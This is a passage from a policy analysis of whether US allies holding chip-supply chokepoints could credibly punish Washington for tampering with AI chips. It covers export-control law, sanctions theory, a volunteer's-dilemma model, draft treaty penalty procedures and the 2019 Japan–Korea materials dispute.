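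Factory tools present the same problem, except in the case of South Korean companies' factories in China. Withdrawing Applied Materials or Lam Research engineers from Taiwan would reduce the output of the factories that American companies most need. But Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China with American equipment. They had standing permission to bring in American tools until the end of 2025, when Washington reportedly replaced it with yearly permits. If Washington refused to renew the permits, both companies would suffer badly, while the plants in South Korea that make high-bandwidth memory could keep running.

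Washington could also keep finished AI chips from its allies. As written, the Foreign Direct Product Rule for these chips covers any destination, so it applies to an Nvidia processor shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Dutch data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced this worldwide coverage. The Trump administration has chosen not to enforce the framework, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), but the text is still in the regulations. Institut Montaigne's *Autonomy or Indispensability* lists President Trump's threats over Nvidia's AI chips among the dangers to Europe.

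Withholding Nvidia's chips is probably the most useful way for the United States to retaliate within the industry, and it works best against countries that are building large data centers. Nvidia would lose some sales, but in a shortage it could sell most of the chips to other buyers. If an ally had just cut American supplies, the United States would even benefit from keeping those chips at home.

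### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The United States has already shown how fast it can withdraw access to an AI model. On June 12, 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, including the company's own employees.

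The order covered foreign nationals, including those in the United States, but not Americans abroad, so Casteels's description of it as suspending access for users outside the United States isn't quite right. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

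The government issued the order because it worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software, not to punish an ally. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and the models were unavailable that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and nothing about the procedure limits it to cybersecurity.

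The order's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the department may not have had it before. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But a court might take months to rule, and an ally could have given in by then.

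An order against one country would probably be easier to carry out than one based on nationality, because companies usually know where their business customers are. Such an order wouldn't do enormous damage today. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and the company found that several other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. That finding covers only one kind of task, however, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down Fable's abilities. An order covering the best models from every American company would hurt more, and the damage would grow each year if businesses and armed forces came to depend on them.

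Keeping its best models from other countries might also suit a government that had tampered with chips to get ahead in AI. American companies would lose revenue, but the restriction would help protect the lead that the government wanted.

### Tariffs, markets and military protection

A tariff on the withheld product would be pointless, so Washington would have to tax something else. Cars are the obvious choice for Japan and South Korea, since they make up more than a quarter of each country's exports to the United States. American buyers would pay part of the tariff, but they wouldn't lose any chips. Taiwan is harder to hit this way because it mostly sells the United States computers and chips, including servers for AI data centers. Tariffs on Dutch goods would draw in the whole European Union, because its members set trade policy jointly.

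If an ally cut off all chip shipments, closing the American market to its companies would be a weak response, because the ally would already have given up those sales. It would work better against a partial cut-off. If Taiwan held up a tenth of its chip shipments, TSMC would still have most of its American revenue to lose. The United States could also threaten a company with financial sanctions, as it threatened SWIFT over Iran.

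Military protection matters more than any of this to Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it supplies most of Taiwan's imported weapons, and Taiwan's defense plans assume that American forces might come. Japan and South Korea have treaties with the United States, host tens of thousands of its troops and rely on its nuclear weapons for deterrence. The Netherlands has NATO neighbors, but American support for Ukraine affects its security too. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* claims that Washington brought that support into the negotiations when it pressed the Dutch to restrict ASML's older machines.

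The United States would be foolish to carry out its largest military threats. Abandoning Taiwan would put most of the world's advanced chip production within China's reach, and leaving the bases in Japan would give up sites that serve American purposes as well as Japanese ones. Smaller steps, such as delaying a missile delivery or canceling a joint exercise, would be much easier to take. Washington would not need to mention chips for Taiwan's government to understand the reason.

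| Ally | What would hurt most | What Washington could do more cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Losing ASML's American light sources | Block ASML's remaining sales to China |
| Taiwan | Losing American weapons and the prospect of help in a war | Delay arms deliveries |
| Japan | A weaker American commitment to defend it | Raise car tariffs, or block sales of Japanese chipmaking tools to China |
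| South Korea | A weaker American commitment to defend it | Raise car tariffs, or refuse tool permits for Korean factories in China |

These are judgments about what each government would fear, and they could change. For example, a Dutch government that expected a Russian attack on NATO would rank military protection first. Taiwan is the most exposed of the four because its worst loss could end its self-rule. The Netherlands is the most able to resist, though ASML would be in serious trouble.

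### Do Dutch machines give Europe leverage over Washington?

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, economists at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argue that Europe could use its position in chips more forcefully. They think it should aim for "sovereignty through indispensability" instead of trying to make everything itself. They note that American controls on lithography exports to China "only function with Dutch cooperation". Holding a chokepoint would give Europe a say in such decisions and a credible way to retaliate, and would give other powers a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied.

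Casteels accepts that the dependence exists but denies that it gives Europe much power. He argues that Poitiers and Schenk treat the Netherlands as if it were Europe, when export controls are a national responsibility. The Netherlands also has fewer substitutes for American markets, components and regulatory cooperation than the United States has for Dutch consent, and it has no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

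The criticism about national responsibility is legally correct but unfair to its targets. Bruegel acknowledges that operational control of exports remains national, and discusses an EU-wide system for sharing information and consulting on cases. Schenk (2026) puts the point more sharply in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, writing that every decision about ASML falls on The Hague alone, "and so does the retaliation". In a policy brief from a Brussels research center, Bora and Rueda (2025) found that EU law provides only for coordination and that the larger member states resist going further. Neither side mentions that national control has an advantage, since the Dutch can act without waiting for 26 other governments to agree.

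Bruegel's claim about Dutch cooperation is too strong. Dutch help makes the controls on China work much better, but the United States has a reasonable substitute for Dutch consent. If Washington ended the exemption, existing American law could cover nearly every advanced machine ASML builds.

The United States has no substitute for Dutch *machines*, which Casteels doesn't address in his comparison. He considers whether the Netherlands can refuse to help Washington restrict China. If the Dutch withheld machines from American factories, the Foreign Direct Product Rule wouldn't provide replacements. On that narrower question, Bruegel has the better argument. The Dutch think tank DenkWerk goes further, urging the government to be ready to limit ASML's exports to the United States in extreme circumstances, according to NL Times' *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank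 urges*. DenkWerk expects that withdrawing parts and service could reduce chip output within weeks, which is faster than YMTC's experience suggests.

Casteels's argument about the relationship as a whole is stronger. Less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe, so the company has no home market to fall back on. The commentator guywj similarly argues in *The Limits of Leverage* that the Netherlands may have the advantage in lithography but is weaker than the United States once finance, cloud computing and American military protection come into the dispute. He adds that ASML stays ahead partly by working closely with its leading customers, so cutting one off would weaken ASML's own technology.

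The European Union as a whole would be harder to intimidate. *Relearning the language of power*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts 67 goods for which Europe provides more than 80 percent of American imports, including EUV machines, insulin and some medical technology. An import share doesn't show how hard a product would be to replace, and few governments would want to threaten insulin supplies. But a dispute with all of Europe would hurt the United States far more than one with the Netherlands. Bruegel's argument would be fairly convincing if Europe pooled its power over exports. For now, the Dutch could do real damage to American chipmaking, but the United States could do more damage to the Netherlands in return.

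### If a smaller producer were caught tampering

If the Netherlands weakened the safeguards on AI chips in its own data centers, Washington could refuse to license new chips for sale there, and American suppliers would probably sell them elsewhere. The Netherlands is a producer state because of ASML, but it buys its AI chips from American companies like any other customer, so blocking further sales would work almost as well against it as against a country that makes no chips or chipmaking equipment.

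South Korea might have a memory company hide an extra circuit in the chips at the base of its memory stacks, or Taiwan might have TSMC alter a processor. The United States couldn't simply stop buying from them, because its own data centers would run short of chips. But it could keep ordering memory and processors while punishing them in other ways. It could refuse the Korean companies permits to ship chipmaking tools to their factories in China, or delay weapons deliveries to Taiwan until American inspectors had access to TSMC's factories.

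The main advantage of the United States' size is that it has dozens of weapons and can choose one that fits the offense and does itself little harm. Taiwan has one exceptionally powerful weapon, and using it against the United States could ruin TSMC. The United States also has the office, legal powers and experience to use its weapons, which Farrell and Newman consider as necessary as control of the hub.

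A larger economy can also bear the same loss more easily. In rough 2025 figures, $50 billion is about 0.2 percent of annual output in the United States, 1 percent in Japan, 3 percent in South Korea, 4 percent in the Netherlands and nearly 6 percent in Taiwan. A dispute that cost each side $50 billion would therefore be a minor problem for the United States but would cause a recession in Taiwan. This is Hirschman's influence effect on a large scale, and it holds even though neither side can make advanced chips without the other.

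If a small producer tampered, *a* in the inequality for deterrence would have to cover any serious punishment, not only a supply cut-off. It would be fairly high because the United States could punish the producer with little harm to itself. If the United States tampered, *a* would be much lower because any country that punished it would have to expect retaliation. Interdependence could therefore deter the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan from tampering while leaving the United States fairly free to do so.

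The gap would narrow if several allies acted together. Washington could easily raise tariffs on Korean cars, but taxing imports from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan at once would push up prices across the American economy. Washington would also have trouble threatening to leave all of its alliances over altered chips in its own buildings. Five governments acting together might withstand pressure that would make a single government give in, as long as none accepted a separate deal.

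## Whether allied governments would choose to act

Five governments might withstand American pressure together, but one of them would have to move first. That government would need a law that lets it stop exports to a friendly country, and it would have to believe that punishing the United States was worth the retaliation.

### What the law allows

Allied export controls grew out of agreements to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and nobody designed them to target the United States. In *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) surveyed these laws for CSIS, a Washington think tank, to find out whether allies could match American controls on China. They found that the allies lack the more powerful American tools, but most can require export licenses for chip equipment that no international agreement covers. In principle, a government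 could use the same powers on shipments to the United States.

| Government | Legal basis | Grounds or scope | Main difficulty if the target is the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, through a 2008 Dutch decree | Public security or human rights | No list of banned customers |
| Japan | Articles 25 and 48 of its foreign exchange and trade act | International peace and security | Has to present an ally as a threat to peace |
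| South Korea | Article 19 of its Foreign Trade Act | Controls that other countries have agreed on | Hard to act first |
| Taiwan | Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act | Strategic high-tech goods, with lists for particular countries and customers | Has to treat its protector like Iran or North Korea |

If American chips in Dutch data centers contained a hidden off switch, the Dutch government could easily cite public security as grounds for acting. It would have more trouble doing so if the only offense was that a laboratory in New Mexico had exceeded a cap on training runs. Japan's wording fits the second case better, because breaking a treaty on dangerous AI arguably threatens international peace.

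South Korean law gives the government more room to join other countries' export controls than to impose its own. Until August 2024, Seoul could add goods to its control list only in line with the established international regimes. An amendment then added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" as a basis, which could let Seoul join a smaller group of like-minded countries. The legal case for stopping memory shipments would therefore be weak if South Korea acted alone and better if it joined the Dutch and Japanese.

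Germany supplies the mirrors and lasers for EUV machines, and its export law is worded more broadly. The government can restrict exports to protect essential security interests or to prevent disturbances to foreign relations, but blocking shipments to America would itself disturb those relations. German officials told Allen and Goldston that allies are in practice exempt from the national control list.

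The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for these controls, would not help. According to CSIS's online edition of the survey, adding an item requires every member's consent and can take three years, and the founding document rules out controls directed against any one state. The United States is a member, so it could veto a new control aimed at itself. EU sanctions require unanimity. The EU's 2023 anti-coercion law requires only a qualified majority and allows export restrictions, but it covers only economic blackmail, so it might help the Dutch, but only after Washington retaliated.

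ASML's EUV machines are on the EU's common control list, but most goods on that list are exported to the United States under a standing EU-wide permit for close partners. To restrict ASML's shipments there, the Dutch government would have to exclude them from that permit, and the EU might dispute its right to do so.

### How fast, and over whom

Governments can write these rules quickly when they want to. The Netherlands and Japan both announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, which Japan enforced from July and the Netherlands from September. But in September 2024, the Dutch government announced an extension that took effect the next day. An official who can already refuse a license doesn't need a new rule and can leave the application undecided.

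Acting slowly gives the target time to prepare. In June and July 2023, as new Japanese and Dutch rules approached, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion a year earlier, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data that Allen and Goldston cite. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

ASML and TSMC would probably obey their own governments' restrictions on goods leaving the Netherlands or Taiwan, because shipping without a required license is illegal. No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule to control goods made abroad, so Japan could block exports of photoresist from Japan but not shipments of photoresist that a Japanese company had made in Oregon.

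Servicing is also harder to stop than shipping. Dutch, Japanese and Korean controls on services cover work connected with weapons of mass destruction and, in the Dutch case, certain military uses. Taiwan has no such controls. License rules can cover spare parts, though, because they are goods. The Dutch government reportedly used this approach when it declined to renew ASML's license to service some machines in China and supply parts for them.

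Allies therefore have enough legal authority for most of the penalties discussed so far, though South Korea is the most doubtful case. Allen and Goldston reach a similar conclusion about China. The Netherlands and Japan used powers they already had, so a lack of authority can't fully explain why they took so long. Their willingness to act also mattered.

### The sanctions paradox

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that governments use sanctions most where they are least effective. He attributed this to how much future conflict the two sides expect.

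If the target gives in to a likely future enemy, it loses whatever they were arguing about, strengthens that enemy and invites more demands. It will put up with a lot of economic pain to avoid this. It gives in more readily to a friend because it loses only what it concedes.

A government will accept losses from sanctioning a likely enemy as long as the enemy loses more, because it cares about their relative strength. It has much less reason to hurt itself to weaken a friend, so it will sanction a friend only if the sanctions would do little harm at home and great harm to the friend.

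Drezner's theory implies that a modest Dutch penalty might achieve quite a lot in deterring American tampering. The United States doesn't expect to fight the Netherlands, so it could open a data center to Dutch inspectors without worrying that it had strengthened an enemy. But the theory also predicts that the Dutch would rarely impose a penalty, and its condition about costs is especially hard for Taiwan to meet, because Taiwan's economy is so much smaller than the American one.

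### How often allies sanction each other

The oldest large collection of sanctions cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. The 2007 edition covers 174 cases, most from the twentieth century, and classifies about a third as at least partly successful. Sanctions against friendly countries succeeded more often than sanctions against hostile ones, as Drezner's theory predicts.

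The collection includes cases of governments putting pressure on their allies. The United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan over their nuclear programs in the 1970s. In 1977 Canada stopped selling uranium to Japan and the European Community until they accepted stricter nuclear safeguards. The Canadian case is encouraging because a middle-sized supplier withheld a critical material from friendly governments and got most of what it wanted. However, Canada didn't depend on Japan or the European Community for its defense.

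The United States imposed or joined the sanctions in well over half the cases. It was the target in only a handful, the best known being the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74.

Allies appear to clash more often in another dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). It has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, partly because it includes threats and ordinary trade disputes, which Hufbauer and his colleagues mostly left out. Allies threaten each other over goods such as steel and bananas, and the United States is sometimes the target. Most of these disputes involve tariffs, though, which are much milder than refusing to supply something the other side can't replace.

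Cases of an ally withholding a critical good from the United States over a security violation are hard to find in either collection. This suggests that *a*, the chance that someone cuts supply, is low, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because few allies have ever held a chokepoint over the United States, and fewer still have had a grievance serious enough to consider using it. The collections also miss threats that worked in private.

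### The volunteer's dilemma

If four governments each hold a chokepoint and all want Washington punished, each would prefer that one of the others do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this problem the *volunteer's dilemma* in 1985.

In his model, every government that holds a chokepoint gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and any that acts loses *c*. If *b* is greater than *c*, a government that holds the only chokepoint will act, because nobody else can. With two or more holders, each has a reason to wait for another to act.

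If all n holders are alike and can't coordinate, the model has an equilibrium in which each acts with some probability. For a holder to be willing to leave its decision to chance, acting and waiting must be worth the same. Acting is worth b − c. Waiting is worth b multiplied by the chance that at least one of the others acts. If each holder stays out with probability q, the two are equal when

b − c = b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

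which gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that all n holders stay out is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Chokepoint holders | Nobody acts if c/b = 0.2 | Nobody acts if c/b = 0.5 | Nobody acts if c/b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 9% | 35% | 72% |
| 4 | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| 5 | 13% | 42% | 76% |

More chokepoints can therefore make punishment less likely. In Diekmann's model, each country becomes less willing to act as the number of potential volunteers grows. If the losses from acting are half the gains, each of two chokepoint holders acts with a probability of 50 percent, while each of four acts with a probability of only about 21 percent. The chance that at least one acts is lower with four holders than with two. The earlier example with five countries kept each one's chance of acting fixed, so adding countries could only make punishment more likely.

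Free riding alone doesn't ruin deterrence, though. In the earlier example of a complete cut-off, the threat worked if *a* was above 10 percent, or above 25 percent when the tampering was harder to expose. With four holders and c/b at 0.5, *a* would be about 60 percent, and it would stay above 25 percent until c/b reached about 0.8. The threat fails mainly when a government would lose nearly as much by acting as it would gain, or more. If c is greater than b for every holder, none of them acts, however many there are.

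If Taiwan halted all chip shipments, c would almost certainly be greater than b, because Taiwan would be risking TSMC's survival and its own defense to uphold a rule that benefits everyone. If the Netherlands delayed spare parts for three months, c might well be smaller than b, but the penalty would also hurt Washington much less.

### Where the model fails

The model gives strange results when the holders differ, as they do here. Suppose that c/b is 0.2 for the Netherlands and 0.8 for Taiwan. In the equilibrium where both leave their decision to chance, the Netherlands has to stay out 80 percent of the time to keep Taiwan undecided, and Taiwan has to stay out only 20 percent of the time to keep the Netherlands undecided. Taiwan would therefore be more likely to act, even though it has four times as much to lose relative to its gain.

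Real people don't seem to behave like this. In experiments Diekmann published in 1993, players who gave up less by volunteering did so more often. Governments would probably also expect the least exposed among them to act first. Since the Netherlands is best placed to resist American counter-pressure, *a* may depend more on what Dutch ministers decide than on how many chokepoints exist.

The holders can also talk to each other, which matters more because retaliation is easier to bear when they act together. Suppose a government loses 1.5 times what it gains if it acts alone, but only half of what it gains if it acts with three others. No government will act alone. But if all four are going to act, and the penalty works only if all of them take part, none has a reason to drop out. They still have to trust each other, because any government that goes ahead could end up alone if the others accept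 a private deal with Washington.

Talks can also delay action, because a government that doesn't want to act can always propose another round, and it will look responsible for doing so.

### Why an ally might act

A hidden switch in chips that run Dutch hospitals and banks would be a scandal in the Netherlands, and voters would expect a response from their own government. Allies would also have less incentive to free ride on one another, because if Japan forced Washington to remove the switches from Japanese data centers, the ones in Rotterdam might remain.

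The Dutch government has recently shown that it will publicly defy Washington over a demand that would cost ASML money. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls before the United States enforced its own. IO+ reported that the Dutch government called the bill's foreign reach "unacceptable", and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten and his trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected to it at high-level meetings in Washington. This doesn't show that the Netherlands would punish the United States, because doing so would probably cost ASML money too, and Dutch economic interests would then discourage it.

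Distrust of Washington has also grown. The Economist reported in July 2026 that many European governments fear the Trump administration is undermining their economic and security interests while seeking its own preferential deals with China. A government that doubts American protection has less to lose by risking it.

Mild penalties make the decision to act much easier. The Dutch government says it prefers case-by-case licensing to blanket bans, and such licensing lets officials slow down a few shipments. ASML would survive the loss of some service income. Its chief financial officer estimated that a full ban on servicing would reduce its revenue by 14 to 15 percent, and delaying service at a few American factories would cost far less.

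The stakes could also become much higher. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, Barnett (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce an agreement. If a prime minister believes that a secret training run could kill everyone in the country, lost chip sales would seem minor by comparison, so b would be far greater than c.

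This argument is odd when the offender is a member, because Washington wouldn't have tampered if every leader were that worried. Its tampering suggests that at least one government had stopped believing in the danger, or thought it could manage the danger better than its rivals could. Other governments might have changed their minds too, so Barnett's reply is more convincing in the first years of an agreement than after two or three elections.

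### Why it might not

Dutch policy on chip exports has depended heavily on the alliance with the United States. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded the Dutch to restrict EUV exports by showing them classified intelligence. An internal defense ministry memo from 2020, quoted by Allen and Goldston, called the United States "our most important strategic security partner" and cited Washington's emphatic appeal not to send EUV technology to China. If the United States were the state tampering with chips, the Netherlands would lose both its main source of intelligence and its main reason for acting.

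The export controls on China show that allies can withstand threats from a large customer. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in 2022 that Dutch cooperation with Washington would have consequences, and the Dutch cooperated anyway. But they had the support of the United States, the world's strongest military power. If they acted against the United States, no comparable power would support them unless they turned to China.

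South Korea has been cautious even when the United States has encouraged it to act. It stayed out of the sanctions on Russia in 2014 and joined only in March 2022, after the full invasion of Ukraine. When Allen and Goldston wrote in early 2025, it still hadn't followed the Dutch and Japanese in restricting advanced chip technology beyond the established international regimes. They attribute its hesitation to its dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation. South Korea would fear American retaliation at least as much.

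The companies would also argue against action. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML know far more than any ministry about what a halt would disrupt, and they could truthfully warn of lost jobs and customers. Citizens would benefit from a well-kept AI agreement only in the distant future, and they might not notice the benefit.

Any of these governments could use ambiguous evidence as an excuse not to act. A government that feared American retaliation could keep asking for more laboratories to test the chips, and the dispute over the EUV machine shows how long such doubts can last. Reluctance to act therefore lowers *d* as well as *a*.

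A complete cut-off looks very unlikely, and the chance that Taiwan would impose one is probably below 5 percent. A quiet Dutch slowdown might have close to an even chance if someone found a backdoor in Dutch data centers. These estimates are guesses, but the Dutch slowdown is probably more likely than the Taiwanese cut-off.

### Penalties agreed in advance

The usual remedy for inaction is to agree on penalties before anyone breaks the rules. A government that imposed an agreed penalty would be honoring a commitment instead of starting a dispute, and it would know that others had made the same commitment. The participating governments could also write the penalties into their own laws, which would give Dutch and Korean officials clearer legal grounds to act than they have now.

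The most detailed published text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows how difficult this is when a producer state is the suspect. It contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and put AI chips under international monitoring. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that believes AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction.

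The treaty would work like this if the Netherlands suspected the United States of a violation:

1. The Netherlands notifies Washington, the head of the treaty's technical body and its Executive Council. Washington has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation isn't satisfactory, the Netherlands can ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at short notice.
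3. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "protective actions".

The deadlines are strict, but the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection of its own buildings, and apparently a finding against itself. Even if the council found a violation, it could only call for sanctions. Each member would still have to decide whether to impose them, so the volunteer's dilemma would remain.

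The allies would have a minor role. The technical body would have to share everything it learned with the United States and China, but not with other members. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, wouldn't formally join, but Scher and colleagues would encourage it to declare itself bound by the treaty's principles, as it does with the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. They allow for a larger council that might include states with particular leverage over AI, which could bring in the Netherlands or Japan. But the council would decide by consensus, so each new member would add another veto.

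These choices make sense for the treaty's main purpose, which is to get the two leading AI powers to sign and then keep other countries compliant. Neither power would readily join a body that could outvote it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a country from taking whatever action it considers necessary for its security. But the treaty is much better suited to punishing a small country than to punishing either of the two states most able to cheat.

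### Taking away the veto

Other agreements have dealt with the veto better. Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes against it within 12 hours, and the accused state has no vote. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar method for penalties. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

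Allied governments might not use even a good procedure. By 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection. States may have worried about offending a partner or about being wrong in public. Both worries would be stronger if the partner were the United States.

Agreed penalties have worked against Washington at least once. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union prepared duties on about $2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs before the duties took effect. The penalty was limited, the EU had an international ruling in its favor, and the issue wasn't central to American security. A secret AI program would be much harder for a president to give up. Washington later blocked the appointment of new judges to the organization's appeals body, which stopped working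 in 2019.

### Would a state keep its promise?

A government that has promised to impose a penalty pays an additional price for backing out, because its other promises become less believable. Call that price r. It will impose the penalty if

b + r > c

A promise therefore helps when the cost of acting, c, is only a little larger than the benefit, b. If slowing the supply of spare parts would cost the Netherlands €600 million and bring it €500 million in benefits, acting would be worthwhile if the reputation it protected were worth more than €100 million. No plausible reputation would make up for losing TSMC or American help in a war.

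Military alliances give a rough idea of how often states keep burdensome promises. In a 2018 study, Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann found that when a war triggered alliance commitments, states kept them about 66 percent of the time before 1945 and only 22 percent from 1945 to 2003. These figures probably understate how reliable alliances are, because attackers tend to avoid countries with dependable allies. Going to war also demands more of a state than delaying a shipment does. But those commitments were to help an ally, whereas delaying a chip-related shipment would punish one.

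Agreed penalties would be most credible if they were small and took effect by default. Suppose ASML's licenses to ship parts to American factories lasted 90 days and could be renewed only if the treaty's inspectors confirmed that they had received the access they requested. If Washington kept the inspectors out, the licenses would expire. Dutch ministers wouldn't have to announce a punishment, and they could truthfully tell Washington that it could end the delay by letting the inspectors in. They could still renew the licenses without the inspectors' confirmation, but they would have to break the agreement publicly.

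The United States would have to accept such a rule when it signed. It might do so if the rule applied to every member, since it would also gain leverage over the others. A government that already planned to cheat would insist on a veto.

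## How chip-producing allies have behaved in past disputes

No government has had to decide whether to punish the United States for tampering with AI chips, because no agreement on governed chips exists. But chip-producing countries have had other disputes in which one side could have withheld chips, machines or materials. Japan restricted exports of materials to South Korea in 2019, though both are American allies. The Netherlands has never withheld any of these from the United States, despite having had several reasons to.

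### Japan and South Korea, 2019–2023

In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans who had worked for it as forced laborers during the Second World War, and a month later it ruled against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries too. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean manufacturers needed. Japanese officials denied that this was retaliation, saying that trust between the two governments had broken down and that South Korea was managing sensitive goods badly.

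The materials were photoresist for EUV lithography, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning chips, and fluorinated polyimide film for flexible screens. According to Korean trade figures that the press quoted widely at the time, South Korea bought more than 90 percent of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and about 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride. In 2018, South Korea imported less than $70 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride and exported more than $120 billion of chips.

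Japan tightened its licensing rules without banning any exports. Its exporters had been able to ship these materials to South Korea under bulk licenses lasting up to three years. From July 4 they needed a separate license for each contract, and officials could take about 90 days to decide. In August Japan also took South Korea off its list of trusted trading partners, which exposed many other goods to similar checks. Japan avoided having to call an ally a threat to peace by presenting the change as an administrative review.

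Shipments of hydrogen fluoride fell to zero in August 2019, according to Japanese customs data, and stayed very low for months. Japan approved its first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks. Samsung and SK Hynix drew on their stocks and hurried to find other suppliers, and neither reported stopping a production line.

South Korea replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride much more easily than Japanese photoresist. Korean companies such as Soulbrain increased their output of purified hydrogen fluoride, and by 2021 South Korea was importing about four fifths less of it from Japan than in 2018. Japan still supplied more than three quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports several years later, and some of the rest came from a Belgian plant partly owned by a Japanese company, JSR. The Belgian supply fits Fuller's argument that a supplier facing export controls will look for a lawful way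 around them. In Keohane and Nye's terms, South Korea was sensitive but not very vulnerable in hydrogen fluoride, and vulnerable in photoresist, which Japan never withheld for long.

South Korea also retaliated by taking Japan off its own list of trusted partners, complaining to the World Trade Organization and announcing that it would leave an intelligence-sharing pact with Japan. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer and clothing, and the number of Korean visitors to Japan fell from about 7.5 million in 2018 to 5.6 million in 2019. Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride lost customers, some of whom did not come back. The United States pressed Seoul to keep the intelligence pact, and South Korea suspended its withdrawal in November 2019, hours before the pact would have expired.

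The controls on the three materials lasted three years and eight months. South Korea's president at the time, Moon Jae-in, never gave in. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted better relations with Japan for reasons other than the controls, including the threat from North Korea. In March 2023 his government announced that a Korean foundation, funded by Korean companies, would pay the victims. Japan lifted the controls that month, and South Korea dropped its complaint. By July, each country had put the other back on its trusted list. Japan got most of what it wanted, probably more because of the change of president than because of a shortage of hydrogen fluoride.

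Japan's 2019 export controls on South Korea are the clearest case of one American ally using a chokepoint in the chip supply chain against another, and they suggest that alliance alone won't stop a government from doing so. They also support the idea that governments prefer slow licensing to a ban, since licensing let Japan speed up or slow down approvals while denying that it was punishing anyone. However, Japan's economy was about three times the size of South Korea's, and Japan didn't rely on South Korea for its defense. An ally that restricted photoresist exports to the United States would be acting against a much larger country. Washington could also press both Japan and South Korea to contain the damage, but nobody would be in a position to mediate between the United States and an ally.

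### Taiwan and South Africa, 2025

Taiwan's one recent attempt to use chip exports for diplomatic pressure lasted two days. South Africa, which recognizes the government in Beijing, had told Taiwan in 2024 to move its unofficial embassy out of Pretoria, the capital, and in 2025 reclassified the office as purely commercial. On September 23, 2025, Taiwan's trade authority announced that, after 60 days, exporters would need approval to ship 47 kinds of goods to South Africa, including processors and memory chips.

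South Africa's foreign ministry pointed out that the country supplies platinum-group metals, such as palladium, that chipmakers use. According to Taiwan, the ministry also asked for talks. Taiwan suspended the rule on September 25. The restrictions never took effect, so neither side lost any trade because of them. The dispute over the office's status continued.

South Africa buys very few chips directly from Taiwan, has no military tie to it and could have bought through dealers elsewhere, so Taiwan risked almost nothing by threatening to withhold chips. It still backed off quickly, which suggests that its government is nervous about using chip exports as leverage at all. One likely reason is that TSMC's customers everywhere want to believe that politics won't affect their deliveries. Halting shipments to the United States, Taiwan's protector and largest chip customer, would be a far bigger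 decision.

### Greenland, January 2026

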